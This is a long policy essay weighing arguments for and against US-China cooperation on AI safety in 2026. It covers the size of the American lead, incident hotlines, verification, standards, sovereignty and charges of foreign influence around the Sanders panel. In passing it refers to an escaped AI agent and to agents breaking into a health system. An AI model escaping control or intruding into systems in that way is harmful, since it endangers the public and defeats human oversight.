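But this works only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead for safety. On 21 May 2026 Trump called off an order on AI hours before he was due to sign it, because he feared it would weaken America's lead, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Less than two weeks later he signed a similar one. It asks developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Thirty days is five times Mast's six, but a review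 of that length would not necessarily take away the defenders' head start. If they can use the model while officials examine it, they can fix vulnerabilities during the review.

### How large the lead is

Trump often says that the United States leads China "by a lot" in AI. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, a PolitiFact fact-check (Tuquero, 2026), rated the claim half true in January. Industry leaders and experts put the best Chinese models only a few months behind the American ones, but the United States had a commanding lead in both the quality and quantity of AI chips.

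Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index of model ability, published a more precise estimate the same month. It found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Developers in both countries have released stronger models since January, so neither estimate measures the gap in November.

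The figures in months compare released models on tested abilities. They leave out internal models, such as the one behind the Medicare intrusion, and do not show how well an army or a factory uses the AI it has. The chip comparison covers the capacity to train future models and to run current ones for many users. A country can be a few months ahead in models and much further ahead in chips, as the United States roughly was at the start of the year.

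China leads on at least one measure. According to The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, about seven in ten new open-model releases this year (models anyone can download and modify) derive from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. This counts what developers choose to build on, and many may want a cheap model that is good enough rather than the best one.

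Kratsios told the Delhi summit that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. He also said that more than three-quarters of the billion people using the leading American platforms were outside the United States. He gave no figures for China, so these show how big the American industry is but not how far ahead of China it is.

A gap of only a few months both supports and weakens the critics' case. The United States has little time to spare, so any delay looks serious. But the small gap also makes "whoever wins AI, wins" harder to believe, because a follower would arrive only seven months later. The leader would gain lasting power only if it could do something decisive in that time, or if its AI sped up its own research so much that the gap widened. Both are possible, but the present size of the gap is not evidence for either.

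### Which agreements would cost the lead

Whether a shared slowdown helps the country that is behind depends on how the two sides slow down. Suppose China trails the United States by seven months and both countries accept a ceiling on how capable a model may be. The United States reaches the ceiling first and waits there, and China catches up seven months later. Now suppose both countries instead keep improving their models, but at half the old speed. The difference in ability stays the same, but Chinese developers need fourteen months to cover it, so the American lead measured in time doubles.

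The critics are therefore right about a ceiling, such as the halt to superintelligence that Zeng and Tegmark want. Their case against a slower pace for everyone is weaker. Their best reply is that followers who copy can keep catching up while the leader slows, so a nominally equal slowdown might still shrink the gap. Two House committees spent much of 2026 investigating Chinese open models, including whether developers had made them by unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Kratsios made a similar accusation in Delhi when he said that American companies recognise "the tell-tale signs of American innovation" in rivals' breakthroughs.

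An incident hotline doesn't slow anyone down, so a critic has to object to what its messages reveal. Trump came close to doing so on 26 September, just after the summit that created the hotline. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). This is a fair objection to some kinds of research exchange. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders asked in May that top scientists be free to share technical information and to draw up "redlines" for dangerous behaviour. Some of that information could help a developer build stronger models as well as safer ones. But a warning about an escaped agent needs to identify only the agent and its targets, which is far less information than a rival would need to build one.

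Shared testing methods are a harder case. A good test of hacking ability measures how dangerous a model is, but a developer can also train a model to do better on it. Governments could keep the most sensitive tests to themselves and share the rest, though this would make the exchange less valuable. The lead argument is a reason to be selective about sharing rather than to refuse it altogether.

Critics also argue that regulating AI at home would endanger the American lead. Johnson told CNN in September that the country would lose the race to China "if Congress just races in and does some sort of emergency session." But China itself has more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, and companies there must put training data and models through extensive vetting before release, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Carnegie judged these demands far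 heavier than anything in either version of Trump's order. It does not credit the rules with China's progress and concludes only that a country can regulate AI and compete in it. This evidence doesn't show that a country could cap AI's abilities and still compete, since the Chinese rules Carnegie lists deal with matters such as content, psychological harm and lost jobs.

One of the president's advisers doesn't seem to think that every slowdown would be a disaster. After Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told them to "go ahead" if their unreleased models were that frightening. He said they should stop pretending to need anyone's permission, and that they had a selfish motive, since they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. If losing time would let China win the race, a voluntary pause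 by the leading American companies would do so as surely as a treaty. Sacks's advice makes more sense if he objects to the government imposing a pause, or if he doubted that the companies would pause.

In the Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that the strongest pressure on American companies has come from one another rather than from China. To the extent that she is right, the United States could adopt a domestic rule without losing its lead, provided its companies did not slow down so much that China caught up.

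### Promises that only one side keeps

A critic could think a joint slowdown fair and still doubt that China would carry it out. The Washington Examiner's conservative editorial *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues that any American slowdown "would not be reciprocated and would be costly", and stresses how closely Beijing ties civilian AI to its military and intelligence services.

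The editorial was about Sanders's proposed moratorium on new data centres, which would apply only in the United States. The Washington Post's editorial board called the same moratorium his "worst idea yet", as Common Dreams (2026) reported. China would have no obligation to reciprocate, because nobody has asked it to. This is a strong objection to the moratorium as a way to slow AI development worldwide, but it is not evidence of how China would behave under an agreement that bound both countries. Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026) ties cooperation with China even more closely to a unilateral slowdown. It treats the senator's panel with Chinese scientists as a sign of "AI surrender" and warns of America slowing down "while Beijing leans on the gas", although the panel did not slow anything down.

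A better version of the argument rests on the difference between the two political systems. If an American company broke a treaty, an employee might tell a reporter, as employees of OpenAI did about the German wiki. Congress could hold hearings, and the company could end up in court. A Chinese company that did the same on its government's orders would have much less to fear from the press or the courts. The United States would be exposed if it cheated and might never learn that China had. Critics can add that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned them. A Wall Street Journal opinion piece, reprinted in part in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing*, argues that the Chinese government should not be considered a reliable partner because it is repressive at home and wants to displace the United States.

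Critics do not need to assume that China would lie, because it could weaken an agreement openly. The Daily Wire column argues that Beijing might exempt military research, dispute American measurements, or decide that a model falls below the negotiated threshold. If a treaty banned training above a certain amount of computing power, a laboratory could use better methods to get the same ability from less computing power, and its government could truthfully report that it had complied. The column also asks why China would agree to freeze work in a sector it considers vital.

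The temptation to cheat may be greater with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or health care. With AI, the model that would help an army may also help a hospital or a factory, so a government that gives it up would lose both benefits. The institute concludes that disarmament is much harder in an AI race than in a nuclear one.

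All this applies strongly to limits on development, where a country that keeps its word can lose months it will never recover. The risk is smaller with a hotline. If China joined one and then kept quiet about an accident, the United States would be about as well off as it was without the hotline, unless its officials had come to rely on it. A false message that persuaded the Americans not to answer an attack could do more harm. The United States might also report its own accidents faithfully and get nothing in return, but it could notice this and stop.

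Sharing testing methods requires even less trust. American evaluators can try a Chinese method on an American model to see whether it works. China might take more than it gave, which would be annoying but wouldn't leave the United States exposed. Trust becomes a problem again once one government relies on the other's test results, because it has to believe that the other side tested the right model and reported what it found.

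### Who sets the standards

On the day of Sanders's panel in April, Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. He also objected to the panel's foreign speakers, but his point about standards doesn't depend on their nationality.

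The Washington Examiner editorial argues that standards, norms and international rules tend to follow power, so a country that gave up its lead would also give up its influence over how the world uses AI. On this view, if the United States slowed down first, it would lose the means of persuading others to adopt good rules.

"Standard" here can mean a technical protocol that lets one company's agents work with another's, a safety test that a model must pass before anyone can sell it, or the political content of the models themselves. Kratsios told the Delhi summit that American models came "without embedded political orthodoxies". The contrast with China has some basis, since Carnegie notes that the first Chinese AI regulations were meant to keep the technology from disrupting the country's censorship. A government that builds its public services on a Chinese model might take some of that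 censorship with it. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because the harm does not depend on who wins a race.

Power helps a country set rules, but having the best model is not the only source of it. The European Union has no developer to match the leading American ones, yet its AI Act binds them because they want European customers. Low prices can also give a country influence. On 20 November 2026 two House chairmen published *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, a House Select Committee on China report on American companies that build consumer products on Chinese open models. The committees asked, among other things, whether American policy was leaving companies to choose between expensive or closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. If developers settle on the cheaper models, Chinese companies will shape many everyday standards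 even while the United States has the strongest model.

Critics can fairly say that a slowdown would make this worse, because Chinese companies would keep releasing cheap models while American companies waited. But an American lead at the frontier doesn't solve the problem. The United States would need to offer good open models at prices companies will pay, which it could do whether or not it was talking to Beijing.

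The standards argument can favour some kinds of cooperation. If the leader gets to set the rules, and the lead is only months long, the United States has reason to propose common testing methods soon. Bessent seems to reason this way and to want the lead partly as leverage with China. In June he repeated his view that China will talk because the United States is ahead. A critic can still object to giving China an equal say in drafting the standards, or to requiring American regulators to accept a Chinese certificate. Neither objection applies to a hotline, which sets no standards for building or using AI.

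### No authority above the nation

Vice-President JD Vance gave the administration's first major speech on AI in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025). According to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), his first priority was to make American AI the global gold standard, and his second was to avoid excessive regulation.

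Much of Vance's speech was about the lead. He called the United States "the leader in AI" and said the administration planned to keep it that way, in a passage reprinted in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. But he also argued about authority, warning that the United States would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. The Associated Press (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Stancy's *'Deregulatory flavor'* (2025) reports that he also cautioned against working with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI.

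Kratsios developed the argument a year later in Delhi. He said that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local", and added, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He described international efforts as either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination. He said that talk of speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps poor countries out of the AI economy, and that central control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. He also warned that fear might lead the world to abandon AI, as he believes it did nuclear power, which he regards as a foundation for abundance.

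Unlike the lead argument, this one would apply just as well if the United States were behind. It also has a respectable democratic basis, because voters can't remove an international committee the way they can remove a legislator who passes a bad AI law. According to Pekingnology, the Washington Post's editorial against Sanders's cooperation proposal, which called it a dangerous "fantasy" in the headline, noted that Xue and Zeng had argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. Many Americans who would accept a deal between two presidents would object to a UN role.

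Kratsios's choice between symbolic and sacrificial cooperation leaves out many options, however. An incident hotline would be useful without giving foreign officials power over American companies. A treaty would constrain the United States, but only on terms its own government had accepted, as with arms control and trade agreements. The sovereignty argument is strongest against a body that could later impose new rules on countries that object to them. Kratsios singled out the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which he accused of an "atmosphere of fear", but the Dialogue is a discussion forum and has no such power.

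The sovereignty argument also supports other countries' right to regulate. Kratsios urged his listeners to seek "sovereign policies within your borders, under your control". By that principle, the European Union may decide what American companies must do before they sell a model in Europe, and Australia may punish a developer whose agents break into its health system. Vance's complaint about foreign rules for American companies fits better with the argument about keeping the lead, since those rules may slow the companies down. Critics who use both arguments have to say which takes priority when a foreign parliament regulates an American company.

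The administration nevertheless endorsed the Delhi Declaration at the end of the summit where Kratsios spoke. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) took this as a sign that Washington might support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global governance. Research exchange, a hotline and shared testing methods could all take that form.

### Talking to the rival

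Trump's statements that autumn are hard to reconcile as one policy. On 14 September he wrote that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On 24 September, hours before he discussed AI with Xi, he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice), according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is*. His government then agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese competitors, as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported.

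KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" on 20 November was a new move for him, since he had insisted that regulation would help China. The promise followed a series of US technology outages that had led him to replace the White House cyber director. The guardrails might limit AI development, or they might only be another name for the dialogue.

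Most of this fits an administration that objects to limits but not to talks with Beijing, since the September terms contain no limits. Critics who see every conversation with Beijing as a concession therefore disagree with the administration whose race policy they defend. They might reply that talks about accidents will lead to talks about limits, and Trump's promise of joint guardrails gives them some reason to worry.

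Chip sales to China are a more direct test of how much anyone values the American lead. The United States has its widest advantage in chips, and every shipment gives Chinese developers more computing power to train and run models. Someone who opposes a hotline to protect the lead therefore has a much stronger reason to oppose the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured them, while Bessent has been more hawkish. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips", and that he could accept selling none, although China would then make its own.

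## The charge that AI safety cooperation is foreign influence

Critics who think cooperation would make the United States lose its lead often also object to the people recommending it. They reason that China gains if American companies slow down, so Americans should be suspicious when someone connected to the Chinese government suggests a slowdown. The objection drew national attention in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders put two scholars from Beijing on a panel at the Capitol. By September, members of Congress had raised versions of it with the FBI, the Justice Department and the Treasury.

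### The guests on the Sanders panel

Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, academics who also advise the Chinese government, joined the discussion on 29 April by video. Xue, of Tsinghua University, is a Counsellor of the State Council, an advisory post attached to China's cabinet. He chairs a national expert committee backed by the Ministry of Science and Technology, and Zeng is a member. Fox News reported that Xue had also helped set up a national AI safety body with Communist Party backing. Outside China, Xue is a senior fellow at Brookings in Washington, and Zeng has served on a United Nations advisory body on AI.

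The criticism began two days before either of them spoke, when Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wrote on X that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus AI, a startup whose founders had already moved to Singapore. He argued that China was shutting American companies out of its best AI while Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table". Treasury Secretary Bessent also objected to foreigners weighing in on American rules.

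Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, went furthest. He told Fox Business that Sanders was a threat to national security, according to Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat*, a digest of other outlets' coverage. The digest added that there had been no public finding of an intelligence breach. A week earlier, in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), Crawford and Brian Mast said China was trying to "cheat and steal its way to winning" through smuggling, distillation and remote access to American technology. A public discussion of AI risks does not give China any of these.

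Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made a more careful objection. He told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought they were overstated. He said Americans should be asking about child safety, community impact and lost jobs, but should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in those discussions. His objection assumes that Xue and Zeng took part on the Party's behalf, which their advisory posts make possible but do not prove.

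Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading American and Chinese scientists could sit down too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Trump was due in Beijing the following month. The reply is a good answer to the charge that talking to people close to the Chinese government is disloyal. It is a weaker answer to concerns about Chinese influence on public opinion, because a president meeting Xi bargains for the United States, whereas Sanders gave his guests an audience of American voters.

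In the transcript published by Pekingnology, he introduces Xue to the audience as the chair of China's national expert committee and Zeng as a member, but does not mention Xue's post with the State Council.

### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's three "vectors"

The fullest version of the charge appeared on 18 May in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure. Sam Lyman, its head of research, wrote the report. He used to be Bessent's chief speechwriter, and before that he worked for Riot Platforms, a digital-asset and AI infrastructure company. He calls the Sanders panel "the culmination of an influence campaign" and divides the campaign into three "vectors".

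Lyman starts with foreign state media. In October 2025 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for rising energy prices in parts of the United States. The official outlets China Daily and Global Times criticised American data centres the following spring, while Russia's RT promoted campaigns to ban them in four states. Lyman contrasts this with China's domestic policy, under which the state pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres. The contrast is a good reason to doubt that CGTN is worried about American electricity bills. But Lyman also calls Americans' concerns about energy costs legitimate, so a self-interested broadcaster may be repeating a complaint that people already had.

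Another channel for influence is the network of Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. Lyman cites a 2023 New York Times investigation, which found that groups Singham funds produce material closely aligned with Chinese government positions. Lyman also cites a Fox News count that Singham sent about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. Since November 2021, one of the groups, Tricontinental, has published articles against American restrictions on chip exports. In January 2026, CodePink, an anti-war group that Singham's wife co-founded, linked its opposition to data centres to a fight against "the new Cold War on China".

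Lyman argues that the network works as one operation, but his evidence varies in quality. The Times found that the groups had shared one another's material hundreds of times and interviewed one another's representatives without disclosing their ties. Lyman adds that two of the outlets published articles about AI on the same day in March 2026, which he calls "often the signature of a coordinated messaging operation". The shared date is weak evidence of coordination because one article was about how China was overcoming American technology controls and the other was about AI in the war on Iran.

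The remaining channel is money from foreign billionaires, most of it European. Lyman writes that six foreign-tied charities have given American advocacy groups more than $2 billion. He focuses on the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and on the Oak Foundation, which the British billionaire Alan Parker founded. Some of their grants went to organisations that later signed a December 2025 letter calling for a national moratorium on new data centres. In 2024, for example, the Wyss Foundation gave $1,255,000 to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform, which signed the letter. Lyman connects Oak to Beijing through Oak's grants for reducing the environmental damage of the Belt and Road, China's overseas construction programme. Those grants concern climate policy, and he cites no evidence that Beijing influenced what Oak funds in America.

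More than 230 organisations signed the December letter. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their moratorium bill 107 days later, and Lyman takes that speed as a sign of coordination rather than a spontaneous grassroots movement. The signatories certainly coordinated by signing the same letter, but that does not show that a foreign donor directed any of them.

Almost all of this evidence concerns data centres and export controls. Lyman has very little on the AI safety topics that diplomats and scientists discuss, such as incident notification, testing or limits on dangerous models. Sanders connects the two subjects because he sponsored the moratorium and convened the panel, and his office has said the bill is meant to "slow down the development of AI". But a person can want both more data centres and a hotline to Beijing, as the Trump administration apparently does.

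Lyman leaves room for later cooperation. He writes that there "may come a time" when the United States and China must negotiate over safe AI development, but that until then an honest conversation requires "filtering any foreign influence". That time may have come sooner than he expected, since his former employer, Bessent, said in the same month that the two countries were discussing guardrails, and four months later they agreed to an official dialogue.

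"Filtering" could mean telling listeners where a message comes from or excluding some speakers. Lyman's recommendations favour disclosure. He wants Congress to make advocacy nonprofits reveal foreign funding, the Treasury and the FBI to act on the Singham network's failure to register under FARA, and local officials to make sure the public knows who funds campaigns over data centres. He goes further in his remarks on the panel, where he finds it "telling" that the event happened at all.

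### What Xue and Zeng said, and what the report says they said

Lyman describes the panel as an occasion for two officials to advise the United States on slowing its own AI buildout. He also writes that Xue used it to repeat his position from CGTN that export controls do not work. Pekingnology's transcript does not support the claim about export controls, since Xue never mentions them or chips. A listener might guess from his dislike of talk of an AI race that he opposes the controls, but he does not argue against them.

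The report also misstates how long before the panel the CGTN interview aired. CGTN aired it on 20 February 2025, more than fourteen months before the panel, but Lyman puts it "less than three months" before in one passage and two months before in another. The mistake makes an old interview look like part of the build-up to Sanders's event. Lyman also says that Xue called the export controls "counterproductive", although he had earlier correctly presented the word as part of CGTN's summary of the interview.

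It is partly right to describe the scholars as advising America to slow down. Zeng wanted a halt to superintelligence, and American companies would have to stop along with everyone else. But he was asking the same of China, and he told the audience, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI." Xue asked for joint work on safety standards and technology. Lyman treats a bill on data centres as the campaign's legislative result, but neither man mentioned data centres. Sanders had introduced the bill a month before the panel, so the panel cannot have produced it.

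Some of what Lyman found about the two men holds up. Zeng wrote in China Daily in 2022 about a "shared future for mankind", one of Xi's foreign-policy slogans, and Global Times has published him on AI at least four times since 2023. China Daily and Global Times featured Xue at least six times in 2024 and 2025. Both men present Chinese views of AI governance in state-controlled outlets. But Lyman offers no evidence that anyone in Beijing arranged their appearance at the Capitol. His conclusion is also more cautious than his introduction. He leaves it to tax officials and intelligence agencies to find out whether the three vectors "formally coordinate". If that is an open question, he cannot yet know that the panel was the culmination of a single campaign.

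### The charge reaches Congress

Republican lawmakers took up the report within weeks. On 4 June Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two of his subcommittee chairmen wrote to FBI director Kash Patel and the co-chairs of the president's science advisory council. They wanted information about evidence that "strongly suggests" foreign campaigns to slow American AI and block its infrastructure, according to the committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts*. Guthrie was already speaking of a "disinformation campaign" when he made the request. The chairmen asked for a briefing by 18 June, according to Particle News' *House Republicans Seek Briefing on Alleged China Links to Anti–Data‑Center Campaigns*. They relied on Lyman's report and on one by Power the Future, a group that traced billionaires' donations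 to opponents of data centres.

On 10 June, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas wrote to the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, to request a full Justice Department investigation of foreign efforts against the building of American AI infrastructure (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026). He sent a copy of the letter to the director of the CIA. He accepted that Americans have valid concerns about energy and natural resources. He also cited the Sanders panel, saying that two of its four speakers were "Chinese government affiliates" and that Tsinghua hosts defence research laboratories.

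Cotton's letter makes several of Lyman's claims sound stronger. Lyman left open whether the vectors were coordinated, but Cotton describes "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party". He says that charities tied to the campaign have reportedly given more than $2 billion. A reader could easily take this for Chinese money, though the donors Lyman discusses are mainly European. Cotton also writes that "various investigations" have found the Chinese government to be the Singham network's "ultimate paymaster". The phrase comes from Lyman's account of a Delhi police chargesheet, which sets out police accusations for a court to decide. Lyman himself blurs the difference between an accusation and a court's finding when he writes in his conclusion that the Chinese source of the money was "judicially identified".

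Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five colleagues made more specific requests in a letter to Blanche on 21 July. The letter (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026) asks the department to examine four matters and share its findings with Congress: whether groups disclose funding connected to adversarial governments, whether any organisation that campaigns on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA, whether nonprofits are hiding foreign influence on technology policy, and whether federal agencies need to coordinate more closely. Investigators could answer yes or no to each question. The members had more evidence by then, because OpenAI had reported in June that covert accounts, probably run from China, had joined the American argument over data centres. Even so, the letter's opening paragraph already refers to "this foreign interference".

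The tax inquiry came from Jason Smith, chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on China. On 22 September they wrote to Bessent and to Frank Bisignano, chief executive of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). According to *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, the chairmen asked whether tax-exempt groups had willingly served foreign-aligned interests. They also asked whether intermediaries or donor-advised funds (charity-managed accounts through which donors give) had concealed money directed from abroad.

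They sent the same two officials a separate letter in April, which the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (2026) describes. That letter was about political activity by groups linked to the United Front, the Chinese Communist Party's system for building influence outside the Party, and not about AI.

Before the IRS had answered, Smith said the opposition to data centres was "not an organic grassroots movement" but a machine with Singham "at the helm". His committee had subpoenaed three Singham-funded groups in July, and in October it sent them letters that appeared to threaten their officials with depositions, according to *Investigations of US Nonprofits*, a tracker kept by ICNL, which works on nonprofit law. The tracker also lists letters the House Science Committee sent on 10 September asking environmental groups,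 including the Sierra Club and 350.org, for documents about their foreign funders and whether they had considered registering under FARA.

Bessent was in the middle of the AI talks with Beijing when the chairmen asked him to look for Chinese influence on the AI debate. Two days after their letter, Trump discussed AI with Xi at the White House. The two tasks are compatible, since a government can negotiate with a rival while policing its hidden activities at home. The requests, as their senders described them, concern data centres, funding and disclosure, not an incident hotline or joint research.

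Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, believes the country "desperately" needs the data centres. But NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, counted him among those who questioned whether tying the centres' opponents to China was a useful tactic. Another worry is that officials may use tax law against political opponents. In a letter of 2 September posted by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senators warned Bessent and Bisignano about reports that the Treasury planned to single out left-leaning nonprofits before the midterm elections. They noted that federal law forbids senior executive officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. The letter was not about AI, but the same two officials received the request about data-centre campaigners three weeks later.

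### Before China, Europe

Critics were already making the charge about Europe eighteen months before Lyman's report. On 21 November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained to Attorney General Merrick Garland in a letter that European governments had "moved to regulate within the United States" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He named a British nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and argued that it should have registered under FARA. He asked for any record of its registration, its correspondence with the Justice Department on the subject, and the department's communications with it and other "foreign counterparts" under the Justice AI programme.

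Cruz's letter dealt with AI safety coordination much more directly than the letters of 2026. He wrote it in response to a San Francisco conference on safety frameworks for frontier AI, which the Centre was hosting with Britain's AI Safety Institute in the same week as the first meeting of the network of institutes. He also objected to the American government's agreement with Britain to align the two countries' methods for evaluating models, and to the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Voters had a fair claim to know about these arrangements, and Cruz complained that the administration had not given Congress the British agreement or sent the treaty to the Senate for ratification. But an American government had chosen to cooperate, which is different from a foreign group acting in secret.

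Cruz's evidence against the Centre was that it was based and led in Britain, that most of its officers and directors were foreign citizens, and that it did research with the British institute, commented on proposed American policies, spoke at a Senate forum and lobbied in Washington. This shows a foreign organisation trying to influence American policy, but the letter does not identify any occasion on which the British government ordered or paid for that work. The Senate Commerce Committee's headline, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), is appropriately cautious in saying "potentially".

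In his letter, Cruz described China as the country that would benefit if the United States copied European rules. By 2026 critics were accusing China itself of promoting restraint. Both accusations can be true, since a rival may welcome a policy that an ally proposed for its own reasons. But they also show that critics can make the charge against almost any foreign supporter of AI regulation, including one from a friendly democracy, so a speaker's nationality is weak evidence that the charge is true.

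### The strongest form of the charge, and the four claims inside it

The charge is most convincing when it does not assume a secret plot. The Chinese government wants its country to lead in AI and would probably gain if American companies lost time. Its advisers may sincerely fear the technology, but they have little freedom to oppose official policy in front of an American audience. Xue gave the panel a mostly favourable account of Chinese regulation, admitting to "weaknesses and problems here and there", and Sanders did not ask him about censorship. Zeng said that scientists should keep "a very independent role" and that all four speakers came from science and science policy, but listeners should know that he sits on a government committee.

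A speaker's affiliations are a reason to check what he says, and in this case checking is fairly easy. The two North American panellists, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, hold no such posts and were at least as alarmed as the Chinese guests. If Sanders had invited only the North Americans, the audience would still have heard the case for slowing down and for working with China. The same applies to critics of cooperation. Lyman's past work for an AI infrastructure company does not make his findings false, and readers can take it into account because the institute prints his biography under the report.

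People who speak of "foreign influence" on the AI debate may mean that a speaker has ties to a foreign state, that money came from abroad, that a foreign state is running a covert operation, or that foreign influence changed policy. Each claim needs its own evidence, and proving one does little to establish the others.

State ties are the easiest to prove, and nobody disputes that Xue and Zeng have them. Such ties show that a speaker may have a motive to slant what he says, but not that he acted on instructions. An audience that knows about the ties can take them into account.

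Proving that a group received foreign money requires records that trace the payment from the donor to the group that spent it. Tax filings and published grant lists provide some of these records for groups that oppose data centres. A grant to an organisation that works on many subjects does not show that the donor paid for its position on data centres, and money from a Swiss donor is not evidence of Chinese funding. None of the payments Lyman describes went to the Sanders panel.

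Calling an operation covert requires evidence that somebody hid who was speaking or who gave the orders. CGTN and China Daily publish under their own names, and Lyman says of his three vectors that "none of this is hidden". The fake accounts that OpenAI and the social network X found fit the word "covert" much better, but they posted about data centres and electricity prices. They are not evidence about the two scholars, who appeared on camera under their own names.

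An effect on policy is the hardest to prove, because it means showing that officials or voters would otherwise have decided differently. Lyman counts at least 54 local moratoriums on data centres and cites a Washington Post poll in which support for new ones in Virginia fell from 69 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent in April 2026. These figures show that opposition has grown, but not why. Smith and Moolenaar tried to link it to foreign influence by citing another study from the institute. The study ties the Party for Socialism and Liberation, an American group that the two place in Singham's network, to 21 campaigns in 14 states. It says those campaigns contributed to ten moratoriums, a permanent ban and the loss of four projects. Proving foreign influence on policy would also require showing that residents worried about their bills would not have won in those places without money or direction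 from abroad.

The lawmakers' own language leaves room for this doubt. *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reports that they accused China of feeding a fire, which suggests that it was already burning. The evidence for an effect on cooperation between governments is even weaker. Washington's main step toward such cooperation in 2026 was the dialogue with Beijing, which the Trump administration negotiated after Bessent had publicly criticised the Sanders panel.

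## Objections from China and from countries outside the two powers

Chinese officials and state media also suspect that talk of AI safety serves a rival's interests. Chinese critics fear that cooperation would keep their country behind, while American critics fear that it would end their country's lead. Governments elsewhere object instead that two powers are privately discussing risks that everyone bears.

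Most of the published Chinese criticism comes from officials, state media and experts whom state media chose to quote. It is good evidence of the government's position and weaker evidence of what Chinese researchers think in private.

### Safety as containment

On 30 August 2026, the social media account Yuyuan Tantian set out conditions for the AI talks that the two governments were preparing. The account is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV and often signals official thinking. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, the post accused Anthropic of bad behaviour and said that before any "substantive" discussions, Washington must prove that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also asked all the participants to jointly draw a clear line between real security threats and "mere technological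 competition". Thorbecke reported that the account had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

Xi Jinping had expressed a similar worry in July. He accepted that AI is dangerous and said the world must keep it under human control. But he objected to what other governments might do in the name of safety, and opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others".

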